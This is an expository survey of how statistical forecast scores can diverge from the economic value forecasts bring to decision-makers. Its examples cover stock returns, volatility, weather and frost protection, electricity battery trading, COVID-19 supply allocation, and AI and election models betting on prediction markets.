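A model's R² can improve without changing any trades. Campbell and Thompson replaced negative forecasts with zero, reasoning that no sensible investor would expect stocks to return less than a riskless asset. For a model based on consumption, labour income and wealth, this raised the monthly R² from −1.36% to 0.27%, so the model went from predicting worse than the historical average to predicting better. But an investor who can't sell short holds no stocks whether the forecast is negative or zero, so the improvement has no value to them.

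Cenesizoglu and Timmermann (2012), in *Do return prediction models add economic value?*, compared a large set of stock return models in which both the average return and the volatility changed over time. They found it very common for a model to have a higher squared error than a constant forecast and still add economic value when used to guide portfolio decisions. Models with better statistical performance tended to add more value, but statistical performance explained only a small part of the differences in value between models. Some models may have added value through their volatility forecasts, whose accuracy isn't measured by the squared error of a return forecast.

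Volatility can also reduce the value of a good return forecast. If the highest forecast returns fall in the most volatile months, an investor cannot safely take a large position in those months.

R² can also understate how much predictive information a model contains. According to *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios*, a positive out-of-sample R² requires more of a model than high portfolio returns do, because the model must also predict the returns of portfolios that ignore its forecasts. Estimating those returns lowers R² by roughly one divided by the number of observations used. With 20 years of monthly data, that is about 0.4%, as much as the whole R² of the smoothed earnings-price ratio.

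An average can hide large differences in a model's performance between periods. The R² of the fixed smoothed earnings-price model fell from 1.33% in the earliest period to almost nothing in the latest. *Quantifying the Risk–Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) applies the tools of portfolio evaluation to this problem, using forecasts of the US economy. It treats each period's reduction in forecast loss relative to a benchmark as an investment return, then calculates a Sharpe ratio. A model that beats the benchmark slightly in most periods can then rank above one whose whole advantage comes from a single recession.

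### Forecasts of risk

An investor who underestimates risk takes too large a position, and one who overestimates it takes too small a position. West, Edison and Cho (1993), in *A Utility Based Comparison of Some Models of Exchange Rate Volatility*, point out that these errors are not equally costly. If the true variance is v and the investor uses h instead, the position is v/h times the best one. The share of the best possible utility that the investor gets is

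2(v/h) − (v/h)².

This equals 1 when h = v. The table compares three wrong estimates of a true variance of 1. The log score is for a normal distribution with the correct mean.

| Estimated variance | Squared error | Loss in expected log score | Share of utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.153 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.036 | 11% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.097 | 25% |

An investor who uses the estimate of 0.5 takes a position twice the best size, and the extra risk cancels the whole benefit of investing. Under squared error, this estimate scores the same as 1.5 and better than 2.0. The log score ranks the three estimates in the same order as utility, because it also penalises overconfidence heavily. For risk forecasts, the likelihood can therefore be a better guide to an investor's interests than squared error.

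West and colleagues tested several models on weekly exchange rates between the dollar and five other currencies from 1973 to 1989, together with the interest rates an investor could earn in each currency. The simplest model assumed a constant variance. GARCH models estimated it from recent variances and unexpected changes in the exchange rate, and the other models were autoregressive or nonparametric. GARCH models tended to have both the highest average utility and the lowest squared error, but their advantage was clearer in utility.

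*The economic value of forecasting and strategy gains in volatility timing* (Xu, Aschakulporn and Zhang, 2026) extends the comparison to covariances. A multivariate stochastic volatility model, which treats volatility as a hidden quantity with its own random movements, consistently outperformed two other covariance models. The choice of portfolio strategy also mattered, but there was no clear evidence that strategies that adjust the investor's exposure to volatility do better than standard mean-variance ones.

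### When better forecasts make a worse portfolio

Salcher and colleagues ran an experiment in which they could set the accuracy of the forecasts. They began with a moving average of past returns and mixed in a fraction λ of the next month's actual return:

forecast = (1 − λ) × moving average + λ × actual return.

No real forecaster could do this, but it improved the forecasts in small steps on all the standard measures of accuracy as λ rose from 0 to 0.1.

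For investors who moved in and out of the US stock market as a whole, the Sharpe ratio rose along with accuracy. The results differed for mean-variance portfolios of 10, 20 or 30 US industries drawn from a set of 49. With 30 industries, the average monthly return rose from 1.5% to 25% as λ went from 0 to 0.1, but the standard deviation rose from 142% to 805%. The monthly Sharpe ratio rose to 0.087 at λ = 0.02, then fluctuated and was 0.046 at λ = 0.1. Portfolios of 10 industries did best at λ = 0.05.

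Salcher and colleagues explain that more accurate forecasts also varied more across industries, which led to extreme positions. They call the result counter-intuitive because the method is meant to maximize the Sharpe ratio.

The way they scaled the portfolios probably contributed. A mean-variance investor holds Σ⁻¹f/γ, but Salcher and colleagues divided Σ⁻¹f by the sum of its entries, so the positions always added up to 100% of wealth. If two uncorrelated, equally volatile industries have forecasts of 1.0% and −0.9%, the sum is close to zero, and dividing by it gives positions of 1,000% and −900%. If the forecasts are 0.9% and −1.0%, the sum is negative and the positions are −900% and 1,000%, so the investor buys the industry with the negative forecast and sells the other short. Sums near or below zero become more common as the forecasts spread further apart. An investor who sets the overall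 size of the portfolio by risk aversion doesn't have this problem, so the experiment is better evidence against this portfolio rule than against accurate forecasts.

### Trading costs and risk aversion

Trading costs, like betting fees, make small changes in a forecast worthless. Suppose that over the next month stocks will return either 4% more than a riskless asset or 3% less, and that the investor cares only about the average return. Without costs, the investor should hold stocks whenever the probability of the higher return exceeds 43%. If switching costs 0.5% of wealth, an investor who holds the riskless asset should buy stocks only above 50%, and one who already holds stocks should sell only below 36%. Changes in the forecast between 36% and 50% therefore don't affect what either investor should do.

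Trading costs also reduce the returns from following models whose forecasts change often, even if their average error is low. Campbell and Thompson did not deduct these costs from their results, though they noted that following the historical average also requires some trading. They thought gains of 0.5% a year, which were common in their results, would cover substantial additional costs. For instance, if trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded, a gain of 0.5% covers extra trades worth five times the investor's wealth each year.

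Some gains from forecasting remain after trading costs. *Volatility forecasting for low-volatility investing* (2025) used a range of models to choose and weight stocks from the 500 largest US companies for low-volatility portfolios. The forecasts brought large and significant gains over the usual benchmarks, which rank stocks by past volatility. After trading costs, the best portfolios came from a model fitted to many stocks jointly and from a combination of several models' forecasts.

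If investors can take any position, risk aversion (γ) only divides the gain from using a model, so all mean-variance investors agree on which model is best. If borrowing is limited, they may disagree. With a monthly standard deviation of 4% and a maximum position of 150%, an investor with γ = 1 reaches the limit at a forecast monthly excess return of 0.24%, which is below the average implied by the long-run Sharpe ratio of US stocks. This investor holds the maximum most of the time and benefits only from a model that correctly identifies bad months. An investor with γ = 10 reaches the limit only at 2.4%, so nearly every change in a positive forecast changes their position.

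## Do model rankings change in weather, electricity and epidemic forecasting?

Saving 5 a night means more to a user who could save at most 8 than to one who could save 500. Weather researchers therefore often report a forecast's relative economic value, the share of the possible saving that it achieves:

V = (cost without a forecast − cost with the forecast) / (cost without a forecast − cost with perfect foresight).

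A user without a forecast knows only how often the event happens, and either always protects or never does, whichever is cheaper. A value of 100% means the forecast is as good as perfect foresight, 0% means it adds nothing, and a negative value means the user would do better to ignore it.

In the opening frost example, frost comes on 60% of days and costs 100. The table shows the average daily cost and relative economic value for three growers.

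| Cost of protection | No forecast | Perfect foresight | Model A | Model B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 12 | 25 | 20 | −63% | 0% |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 50% | 50% |
| 70 | 60 | 42 | 50 | 60 | 56% | 0% |

If the cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event, always protecting and never protecting cost the same. The relative economic value is then the share of events correctly predicted minus the share of non-events with a false alarm. This is the Kuipers score from the finance studies. For a grower whose protection costs 60, model A predicts 75% of frosts and gives a false alarm on 12.5% of frost-free days, so its value is 62.5%.

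Forecasts tend to have little value for users who can protect themselves almost for free, since they do so whatever the forecast, and for users whose protection costs nearly as much as the loss, since they rarely have reason to act. Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, found this pattern for most of the variables they tested. They work for Salient, a forecasting company, and compared its machine-learned model, GEM-2, with Google DeepMind's FGN and a physical model. GEM-2 had the highest value for short-range temperature forecasts and, at most lead times, for high daily maximum temperatures. FGN was better at 7 and 14 days, especially for rain, wind and air pressure patterns.

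GEM-2 predicts each day's highest and lowest temperatures directly. Many other models predict the temperature only at fixed times, such as every six hours, so they can miss a low that falls in between. If the temperature is 1°C at midnight, −1°C at 4 a.m. and 2°C at 6 a.m., a model could predict the midnight and 6 a.m. temperatures perfectly and still miss the frost. However, Rauba and colleagues had to estimate the daily extremes for some rival models from their average temperatures, which may have put those models at a disadvantage.

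### A physical and a machine-learned forecast

Raeth and Ludwig compared two ensemble forecasts for Europe. An ensemble is a set of simulated futures, and the share of them with frost gives the forecast probability of frost. One came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose model simulates the physics of the atmosphere. The other came from ArchesWeatherGen, a model trained on past weather data. Both ensembles had 50 simulations per forecast and covered 2021, with forecasts up to 15 days ahead.

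In the frost task, an unprotected crop is lost at or below a threshold temperature θ, safe at or above θ + 3°C, and partly damaged in between. The penalty is 10r for failing to protect a crop that is then lost and 10(1 − r) for protecting a crop that was safe. The grower should therefore protect the crop when the expected share damaged without protection exceeds 1 − r.

The expected damage equals the forecast probability of a temperature at or below t, averaged over every t between θ and θ + 3. The decision thus depends on the predictive distribution only within this three-degree range, while the CRPS adds up errors over all temperatures.

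| Task | CRPS | Costs with the learned model, relative to the physical model |
|---|---|---|
| Frost, 15 days ahead | Similar | Up to 15% lower for hardy crops, up to 11% higher for sensitive ones |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | Similar | Up to 9% lower at high temperature thresholds |
| Wind power, 1 day ahead | Learned model slightly worse | Slightly lower |

The ranking in the frost task depended on the damage threshold, which ranged from −4 to 4°C. Growers of hardy crops, which only severe cold damages, did better with the learned model, and growers of sensitive crops did better with the physical one. Raeth and Ludwig doubt that a general warm or cold bias explains this, because they found no such bias at the longest lead times and the differences in decision calibration remained when both kinds of error were penalized equally.

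In the heat task, a city or health agency decides whether to protect vulnerable people. The learned model did better in the Mediterranean than in central Europe. At a threshold of 36°C, many places in central Europe never got hot enough for either forecast to trigger protection, so both forecasts led to the same costs there.

The two models' costs differed only slightly in the wind power task, in which producers promise one of ten levels of output or switch off. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that this is because the task requires decisions over the whole range of wind speeds and penalizes errors similarly throughout. It therefore tests much the same thing as the CRPS. They also suggest that the learned model did slightly better one day ahead, despite its slightly worse CRPS, because the physical model tended to overestimate wind speeds, which leads producers to promise too much.

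Raeth and Ludwig checked the two models against different records of the weather, which weakens the comparison. They used ECMWF's operational estimates for the physical model and ERA5, a later reconstruction of past weather, for the learned model, which had been trained on ERA5. If one record has more nights near a damage threshold than the other, costs can differ even when the forecasts are equally good.

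A mismatch of this kind doesn't necessarily change the result. Researchers at Google DeepMind first compared their GenCast model with ECMWF's ensemble using the same two kinds of record. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) reports that the findings held when both models were scored against the operational record. But that check measured accuracy, not users' costs, and involved a different learned model. Raeth and Ludwig also report no significance tests, so some of the differences in their single year of data may be due to chance.

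### Misses and false alarms in record weather

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's single best physical forecast with three AI models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. It checked all four against the same reference data. All four gave point forecasts rather than probabilities.

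The physical model generally had the lowest squared error when the evaluation included only cases in which a record was broken. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, because such an evaluation ignores false alarms. On a weighted squared error that covered all cases, the physical model did considerably worse than the AI models at longer lead times. That measure is also skewed, because it penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size.

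The figures for heat records show why the choice of measure mattered so much. They combine forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| | Physical model | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heat records missed | 47% | 73% |
| Share of warnings that were false | 65% | 29% |
| Warnings per actual record | 1.52 | 0.38 |

These figures also indicate that the better model depends on the user's costs. If a user pays C for protection after each warning and loses L for each unprotected record, following the physical model costs an average of 1.52C + 0.47L per record that occurs, and following Aurora costs 0.38C + 0.73L. The physical model is cheaper when C/L is below about 0.23, and Aurora is cheaper when C/L is between about 0.23 and 0.71. Above that range, following either model costs more than never buying protection.

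Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained similar amounts of information about extremes, although Pangu-Weather had the least. Most of the difference in weighted error came from how often each model predicted extremes, which users could correct for if they know the model's record. When rankings change, users may therefore need to recalibrate a model rather than replace it.

### Trading electricity with a battery

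A battery owner makes money by buying electricity in cheap hours and selling it in expensive ones. In Germany's day-ahead market, an auction at noon sets a price for each hour of the next day, so the owner has to use a price forecast to choose those hours.

Serafin and Uniejewski (2024), in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, tested ways of choosing between nine models that forecast these prices, using data from 2015 to 2023. Their trader picks the hours with the lowest and highest median forecasts and places a limit order in each. With an 80% prediction interval, the trader offers to buy at any price up to the 90% quantile of the forecast for the cheap hour. In the expensive hour, the trader offers to sell at any price down to the 10% quantile. Charging and discharging each lose about a tenth of the energy. Buying at 40 euros per megawatt-hour and selling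 at 100 therefore brings a profit of

0.9 × 100 − 40/0.9 = 45.6 euros.

If only one order goes through, the battery may end the day empty or full, and the trader then has to make an extra trade at the market price.

Each day, the trader uses the model that did best over a recent period by one of six criteria. Four of them use pinball loss, which scores a forecast quantile of level q. The loss is q for each euro by which the price is above the quantile and 1 − q for each euro by which it is below. Averaged over all levels, pinball loss is half the CRPS.

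Choosing models by their coverage in the traded hours earned the most profit per megawatt-hour for almost all prediction intervals between 50% and 98%. This coverage is the share of recent days on which both of a model's orders would have gone through. The pinball criteria gave fairly similar profits, but the average over all hours and quantiles did better than averages restricted to the quantiles that set the trader's prices.

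The restricted criteria are closer to the decision but use much less data, which helps explain that last result. Serafin and Uniejewski describe the selection period as 30 days in most places, though once as 182. Over 30 days, the general criterion averages 71,280 losses, while the one based on both of the trader's orders averages only 60. Many of the 71,280 losses are closely related, but their average still gives a more stable comparison of the models.

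### When a trading rule rewards bad forecasts

The success of coverage needs some care too. A model can get perfect coverage in the traded hours by making its intervals extremely wide, so that every order goes through. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices*, show that the trading rule itself can reward such exaggeration. They study a simplified version in which either both orders go through or neither does. Expected profit is then

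probability that both orders go through × average profit when they do.

Wider forecasts raise the first factor and lower the second, because they allow trades with smaller profits. The table shows the calculation for two of the markets that Hirsch and Ziel simulated, assuming normally distributed, independent prices, a 50% prediction interval and no energy losses.

| True mean prices and standard deviation | Standard deviation in the forecast | Both orders go through | Average profit when they do | Expected profit |
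|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 100, standard deviation 10 | 10 (correct) | 56% | 58.5 | 32.9 |
| 50 and 100, standard deviation 10 | 20 | 83% | 53.5 | 44.5 |
| 90 and 100, standard deviation 20 | 20 (correct) | 56% | 26.9 | 15.2 |
| 90 and 100, standard deviation 20 | 40 | 83% | 17.0 | 14.2 |

In the first market, nearly every trade is profitable, so a trader with the correct forecast turns down profitable trades. A trader whose forecast has twice the true uncertainty earns about a third more. In the second market, the trader with the correct forecast does better because they avoid more of the losing trades.

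This is consistent with the rule that a score based on a user's costs is always proper when the user takes the best action under the forecast, because fixed quantiles don't generally give the best limit prices. A trader who believed the correct forecast in the first market would accept almost any price.

The trading rule also does not account for how prices in different hours move together. If both prices are unusually high, the buy order fails, and if both are unusually low, the sell order fails, even though the difference between them may be as large as expected. Model rankings can also differ between profit per megawatt-hour, the measure Serafin and Uniejewski used, and total profit. When Hirsch and Ziel applied the simplified rule to real prices, their most sophisticated models produced the highest total profit, but simpler ones produced more profit per megawatt-hour when the prediction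 intervals were narrow.

### Batteries with a better trading rule

Hirsch and Ziel also let the trader choose the best trades under each forecast of the whole day's prices. They tested seven models on German prices from the end of 2018 to 2023. The three most sophisticated were versions of a model that predicts a full distribution for each hour from past prices, demand and fuel costs. Their CRPS was 10.8, compared with 13.5 for a simpler regression that estimated its uncertainty from past errors and 56.3 for a forecast made of randomly chosen past days.

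For a trader who cared only about expected profit, the models with the best scores also earned the most. With a battery that can charge or discharge fully in one hour and trades once a day, this trader only needs to pick the right hours to buy and sell. A forecast that is 20 euros too high in every hour therefore leads to the same trades as a perfect one.

Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski proposed measures for this problem in 2025, and Hirsch and Ziel describe and extend them. One adds up the hours by which a forecast mistimes the day's highest and lowest prices. Others assess how well the forecast ranks the hours by price. On real prices, the sophisticated models did best on both these measures and the standard scores.

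However, a forecast that works well for one battery may work poorly for another. A four-hour battery has to spread its trades over several hours, so its trades also depend on prices that don't matter for a one-hour battery. Hirsch and Ziel construct forecasts that are perfect for a one-hour battery but lead to poor trades for larger ones.

The ranking by profit did change for cautious traders, who maximised their average return on the worst 10%, 25% or 50% of days. At 10% and 25%, the simpler regression earned the highest total profit, despite its worse CRPS. But it badly understated the risk. For the most cautious trader, returns fell below the model's forecast limit on about 32% of days, when they should have done so on 10%. With the best-scoring versions of the sophisticated model, the figure was about 19%.

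This trader chose to give up some profit in return for fewer bad days, so total profit is the wrong measure. Hirsch and Ziel conclude that it is unsuitable for comparing models when traders are averse to risk. The Sharpe ratio can also mislead. The forecast made of random past days did surprisingly well on it because that forecast led traders to take few risks.

The three sophisticated versions had the same CRPS because they gave identical distributions for each hour and differed only in how they linked the hours. The version that treated hours as independent went below its risk limit on about 24% of days instead of 19%. Unlike an hour-by-hour score, a score for the whole day's prices can detect this difference.

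### Sharing out scarce hospital supplies

In an epidemic, a health agency may have to divide a limited stock of supplies between regions. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, grade forecasts by the shortages that would follow. Suppose the agency has K units, and region i receives x_i and turns out to need y_i. The total shortage is

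Σ max(0, y_i − x_i).

Moving one unit out of a region raises the expected shortage there by the probability that the region needed it. The same unit lowers the expected shortage elsewhere by the probability that the other region needs more than it has. If these probabilities differ, the agency can do better by moving supplies to the region with the higher one. At the best allocation, the forecast probability of a shortage is therefore the same in every region that receives supplies. Each region gets the same quantile of its own forecast, at the level τ that uses up the stock:

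Σ F_i⁻¹(τ) = K.

The allocation score is the resulting shortage minus the part that nobody could have avoided:

Σ max(0, y_i − x_i) − max(0, Σ y_i − K).

Lower is better, and zero means that the agency did as well as if it had known each region's needs in advance.

In an example with two regions, Gerding and colleagues use exponential forecasts with means of 1 and 4. The τ quantile of an exponential distribution is −log(1 − τ) times its mean, so the agency divides the stock in proportion to the means. With 10 units, it sends 2 to the first region and 8 to the second. If the regions need 1 and 10, the second is 2 units short. One unit of that shortage was unavoidable because the regions needed 11 in total, so the score is 1. With 5 units, the agency sends 1 and 4, and the same needs leave a shortage of 6. All of it was unavoidable, so the score is 0.

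If both forecasts are doubled, to means of 2 and 8, the agency expects twice as much need and thinks a shortage much more likely. The ratio between the regions is unchanged, so the agency still sends 2 and 8, and the allocation score is still 1. The log score rises from −4.89 to −4.52 because the original forecasts were too low for the second region.

Doubling has no effect here because both forecasts have the same shape. It would matter if the agency were certain that the first region would need 4 units and had an exponential forecast with a mean of 4 for the second. With 10 units, it would send 4 to the first region and 6 to the second. If both forecasts doubled, it would send 8 to the first, where it would be sure every unit would be used, and only 2 to the second.

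### How the COVID-19 models ranked

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to two-week-ahead forecasts of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions in US states during the Omicron wave of 2021–22. They imagined an agency with 15,000 units of supplies, where each new patient would need one unit. For comparison, they used the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS for forecasts given as a list of quantiles. Its designers chose the usual weights to match the CRPS, not to reflect any public health decision.

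The table shows some of the models, with ranks in brackets. Lower scores are better. Ten models submitted forecasts for 3 January 2022, near the peak, and nine did so for all 13 weeks.

| Model | Allocation score, 3 January | Interval score, 3 January | Allocation score, 13 weeks | Interval score, 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 (1) | 133 (4) | 502 (3) | 81 (3) |
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 873 (2) | 159 (5) | 389 (1) | 70 (2) |
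| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 (3) | 91 (1) | 1,473 (9) | 155 (9) |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 (8) | 102 (2) | 643 (6) | 112 (7) |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 (9) | 129 (3) | 526 (4) | 67 (1) |
| Supplies divided by population | 865 | – | 464 | – |

On 3 January, CU-select forecast too few admissions in most states, which hurt its interval score, but its forecasts reflected the states' relative needs fairly well. JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts were closer to the actual numbers in many states, but an allocation based on them would have given too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California.

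The two rankings were much closer over the 13 weeks than on 3 January. The correlation between them was about 0.83, compared with 0.33 on that date. The same four models came top on both scores, though in a different order. USC-SI_kJalpha, which had the best interval score on 3 January, came last on both scores over the 13 weeks.

Even the longer comparison depends heavily on a few weeks. Mistakes in dividing supplies matter most when total need is close to the stock, because almost any division works when supplies are plentiful, and every region can use whatever it gets when they are very scarce. In six of the quieter weeks, the average allocation score across models was below 100.

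Over the 13 weeks, the COVIDhub-ensemble, which combined many teams' forecasts, was the only model whose forecasts led to better allocations than dividing supplies in proportion to population. By Murphy's notion of value, the other eight would have had no value to an agency that already used that rule, even though their interval scores differed widely.

The size of the stock also affected some rankings. When Gerding and colleagues averaged the 3 January score evenly over stocks from 200 to 60,000 units, CU-select stayed first, but USC-SI_kJalpha fell from third to seventh. The teams had not prepared their forecasts for this use, and Gerding and colleagues had to fill in each distribution between and beyond the submitted quantiles. They acknowledge that scoring forecasts this way after the fact isn't proper.

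### What moved the rankings and what kept them stable

Rankings changed when the decision used only part of the forecast and the models made errors in different places. Frost protection depends on a temperature range of a few degrees, and allocating supplies depends on relative need. An overall score also includes errors that don't affect these decisions, such as CU-select's underestimates across many states.

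The ranking did not always change when a decision depended on only a small part of the forecast. For the one-hour battery, the models with the best CRPS still earned the most for a trader interested only in expected profit. Those models were also better at ordering the hours by price, which was the part of the forecast the trader used. By contrast, the two weather models had such similar CRPS that a modest difference near the damage threshold could determine which one led to lower costs.

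Combining many decisions tended to bring the rankings closer together, as in the wind power task and the 13-week comparison of COVID-19 models. An agency that makes the same decision every week benefits from a model that does well on average over time, but a good average across users doesn't help a grower with a sensitive crop if it comes from helping growers with hardy crops.

Some of the reversals came from the way researchers turned forecasts into payoffs. The quantile trading rule did not choose the best trades, and cautious traders were not trying to maximize total profit. The frost and allocation studies avoid both problems, but their costs are hypothetical. Raeth and Ludwig looked for weather-dependent decisions with published cost functions and found none, so they constructed their own.

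## Do the best-scoring AI and election forecasters win the most when they bet?

The costs in the frost and hospital studies were hypothetical, but prediction markets have real ones. On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, and a contract's price serves as the market's probability of that event. An evaluator can therefore use past prices to calculate what someone would have won or lost by betting according to a forecaster's probabilities.

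The result depends on the betting rules. Evaluators usually buy a Yes contract when the forecast is above the price and a No contract when it is below. They may stake a fixed sum, buy a single contract, or bet more when the forecast is further from the price. They also have to choose which price to use in the simulation. A buyer usually pays slightly more than the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' offers, and often a fee, so a simulation that uses midpoints and ignores fees overstates the profit.

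Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5, a Yes contract costs 40 cents, a No contract costs 60 cents, and there are no fees.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Contract bought | Expected payout per $1 staked | Expected profit when stakes grow with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (copies the market) | 0.260 | None | – | 0 |
| 0.50 (the truth) | 0.250 | Yes | $1.25 | $0.020 |
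| 0.36 | 0.270 | No | $0.83 | −$0.008 |
| 0.80 | 0.340 | Yes | $1.25 | $0.080 |

To make a profit, a forecaster has to differ from the market price in the right direction. The forecaster who copies the price has the second-best Brier score but no reason to trade. A forecast of 0.36 scores almost as well but loses money, because the price lies between it and the true probability. The forecast of 0.80 has by far the worst Brier score but, as with Kelly's fixed-stake gambler, earns as much per dollar as a forecast equal to the true probability.

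The last column uses a staking rule from Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* If p is the forecast and q is the price, the bettor buys 2(p − q) Yes contracts, or 2(q − p) No contracts when p is lower. With y = 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the profit is

2(p − q)(y − q) = [(q − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − q)².

The expression in square brackets is the forecaster's lead over the market in Brier score. The last term is the squared disagreement, which is never negative. So under this rule, a forecaster with a better expected Brier score than the market always has a positive expected profit, as long as the stakes are too small to move the price. A forecaster with a worse score can also expect a profit. The forecast of 0.80 is 0.08 behind the market in Brier score, but the disagreement term adds 0.16, which leaves a profit of 0.08.

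### AI models in 2025

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) graded 23 versions of AI language models with Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses Kalshi's markets. The test covered 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sport. One event could include many yes-or-no markets, such as one for each team that might win a title. All the models received the same news and current market prices, so any of them could have copied those prices.

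The average return is the average payout per $1 bet, when $1 is bet on every market on whichever side the model's probability makes more attractive. A return of 1 is break-even. The table shows some of the models. Ranks in brackets are out of 24 entries, one of which repeats the market's probabilities. Calibration error is the average gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies.

| | Brier score | Calibration error | Average return, with 95% interval |
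|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 0.184 (1) | 0.042 (4) | 0.943 ± 0.042 (6) |
| Market probabilities | 0.187 (3) | 0.069 (19) | 0.899 ± 0.043 (10) |
| o3 | 0.188 (5) | 0.030 (1) | 0.959 ± 0.109 (5) |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 (6) | 0.043 (5) | 0.864 ± 0.052 (21) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 (10) | 0.054 (11) | 0.982 ± 0.093 (1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 (16) | 0.058 (12) | 0.970 ± 0.104 (2) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 (24) | 0.165 (24) | 0.884 ± 0.058 (14) |

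Twenty of the 24 Brier scores lie between 0.18 and 0.22. A constant forecast of 0.5 would score 0.25. The models rank differently on the three measures, and none broke even. GPT-5, which had the best Brier score, got back 94 cents per dollar bet. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest return, but its interval runs from 89 cents to $1.08, which includes the returns of most of the other entries. The interval for its Brier score is three times as wide as GPT-5's, which suggests it forecast far fewer events.

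Prophet Arena's rule stakes $1 on each market, even for a forecaster who agrees with every price and so has no reason to trade. At accurate prices with no costs, those bets would break even on average. The market's own return was 90 cents, probably partly because the Yes and No prices can add up to more than $1. This matters most for long shots. If a contract worth half a cent costs one cent, a $1 stake on it returns 50 cents on average. GPT-5 therefore did somewhat better than a bettor with no opinion of their own, when neither could decline a bad bet.

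Yang and colleagues also ranked the models by Sharpe ratio to account for the large swings in returns. On that measure o3 came first and Claude Opus 4.1 fell to 14th. But every ratio was negative, and for a given loss, more volatile returns produce a better Sharpe ratio, because dividing the loss by a larger standard deviation brings it closer to zero.

A Kelly bettor can go broke following overconfident forecasts that have a good Brier score. If a forecaster gives probabilities of only 0 or 1 and is wrong 1% of the time, the Brier score is an excellent 0.01, but the bettor loses everything at the first mistake.

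A Brier score is a poor guide to profit without market prices for comparison. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave four Claude models Polymarket questions with no news or prices. On questions that ended after mid-2025, the models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, similar to the better models in Prophet Arena. A constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of Yes scored worse, at about 0.216. The models had therefore learned something useful, but traders might have known it too.

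### Models that beat the market in 2026

Gu and colleagues, who include members of the Prophet Arena team and a researcher at Kalshi, tested 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket events. They simulated bets on 94,453 forecasts at the prices buyers would have paid, assuming the bets didn't move those prices. The table shows five of the stronger entries under the staking rule based on the Brier score. All figures are percentages of the money staked, and the letters stand for different prompts.

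| Model | Lead over the market in Brier score | Disagreement term | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | 11.7 | 27.2 | 38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.9 | 15.9 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | 32.2 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | 22.9 | 7.3 |

The first three models forecast better than the market and made significant profits, so the best models of 2026 improved on the 2025 result, at least in simulation. Most of the 18 models still lost money. GPT-5.5 (B) made a profit despite a worse Brier score than the market, and the 95% interval for its return was 2% to 33%. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned more than Claude Fable 5 because it disagreed with the market more, although its lead in Brier score was slightly smaller relative to the money staked. These comparisons are rough because the models forecast different sets of events.

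Returns depended heavily on the staking rule. Betting on Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts returned 39% with stakes in proportion to the disagreement and about 9% with the money concentrated on the largest disagreements. Betting with full Kelly stakes lost everything, both for Gemini and for three of the other four models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Kelly betting gained about 1,250%, but the interval ran from losing nearly everything to gaining more than a hundred million per cent. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that kept the forecasts the same and changed only how an AI agent selected bets, sized them and limited risk. These changes improved the results materially, though the findings are preliminary.

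Forecasters with the same Brier score can earn different amounts even when they use the same staking rule. Gu and colleagues built four artificial forecasters that differed in how far they strayed from market prices and how often their boldest bets won. When all four beat the market's Brier score by the same margin, their returns ranged from 38% to 49%. When all four trailed it by the same margin, their losses ranged from 30% to 77%.

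### Election models against Kalshi

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compares Kalshi's prices with three poll-based models during the last month of the 2024 US election campaign. A simulated trader believes one of the models and buys one contract a day in each contest, on the side the model favours. Returns are in cents per dollar staked, before fees.

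| Contests | Kalshi's Brier score | FiveThirtyEight's Brier score | Return from believing it | The Economist's Brier score | Return from believing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | 0.185 | 0.252 | −92 | 0.252 | −100 |
| 7 battleground states | 0.182 | 0.230 | −83 | 0.213 | −50 |
| All 56 state and district presidential contests | 0.041 | 0.053 | −8 | 0.046 | −1 |
| 19 Senate races | 0.090 | 0.094 | +5 | 0.108 | −7 |
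| 24 House districts | 0.241 | 0.192 | +58 | – | – |

The third model, Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin, forecast only the national race, where it scored 0.241 and a bettor who trusted it would have lost 92 cents per dollar. None of the models would have made a bettor money in any group of presidential contests. In the Senate races, FiveThirtyEight scored slightly worse than Kalshi, but a bettor who trusted it would have earned 5 cents per dollar.

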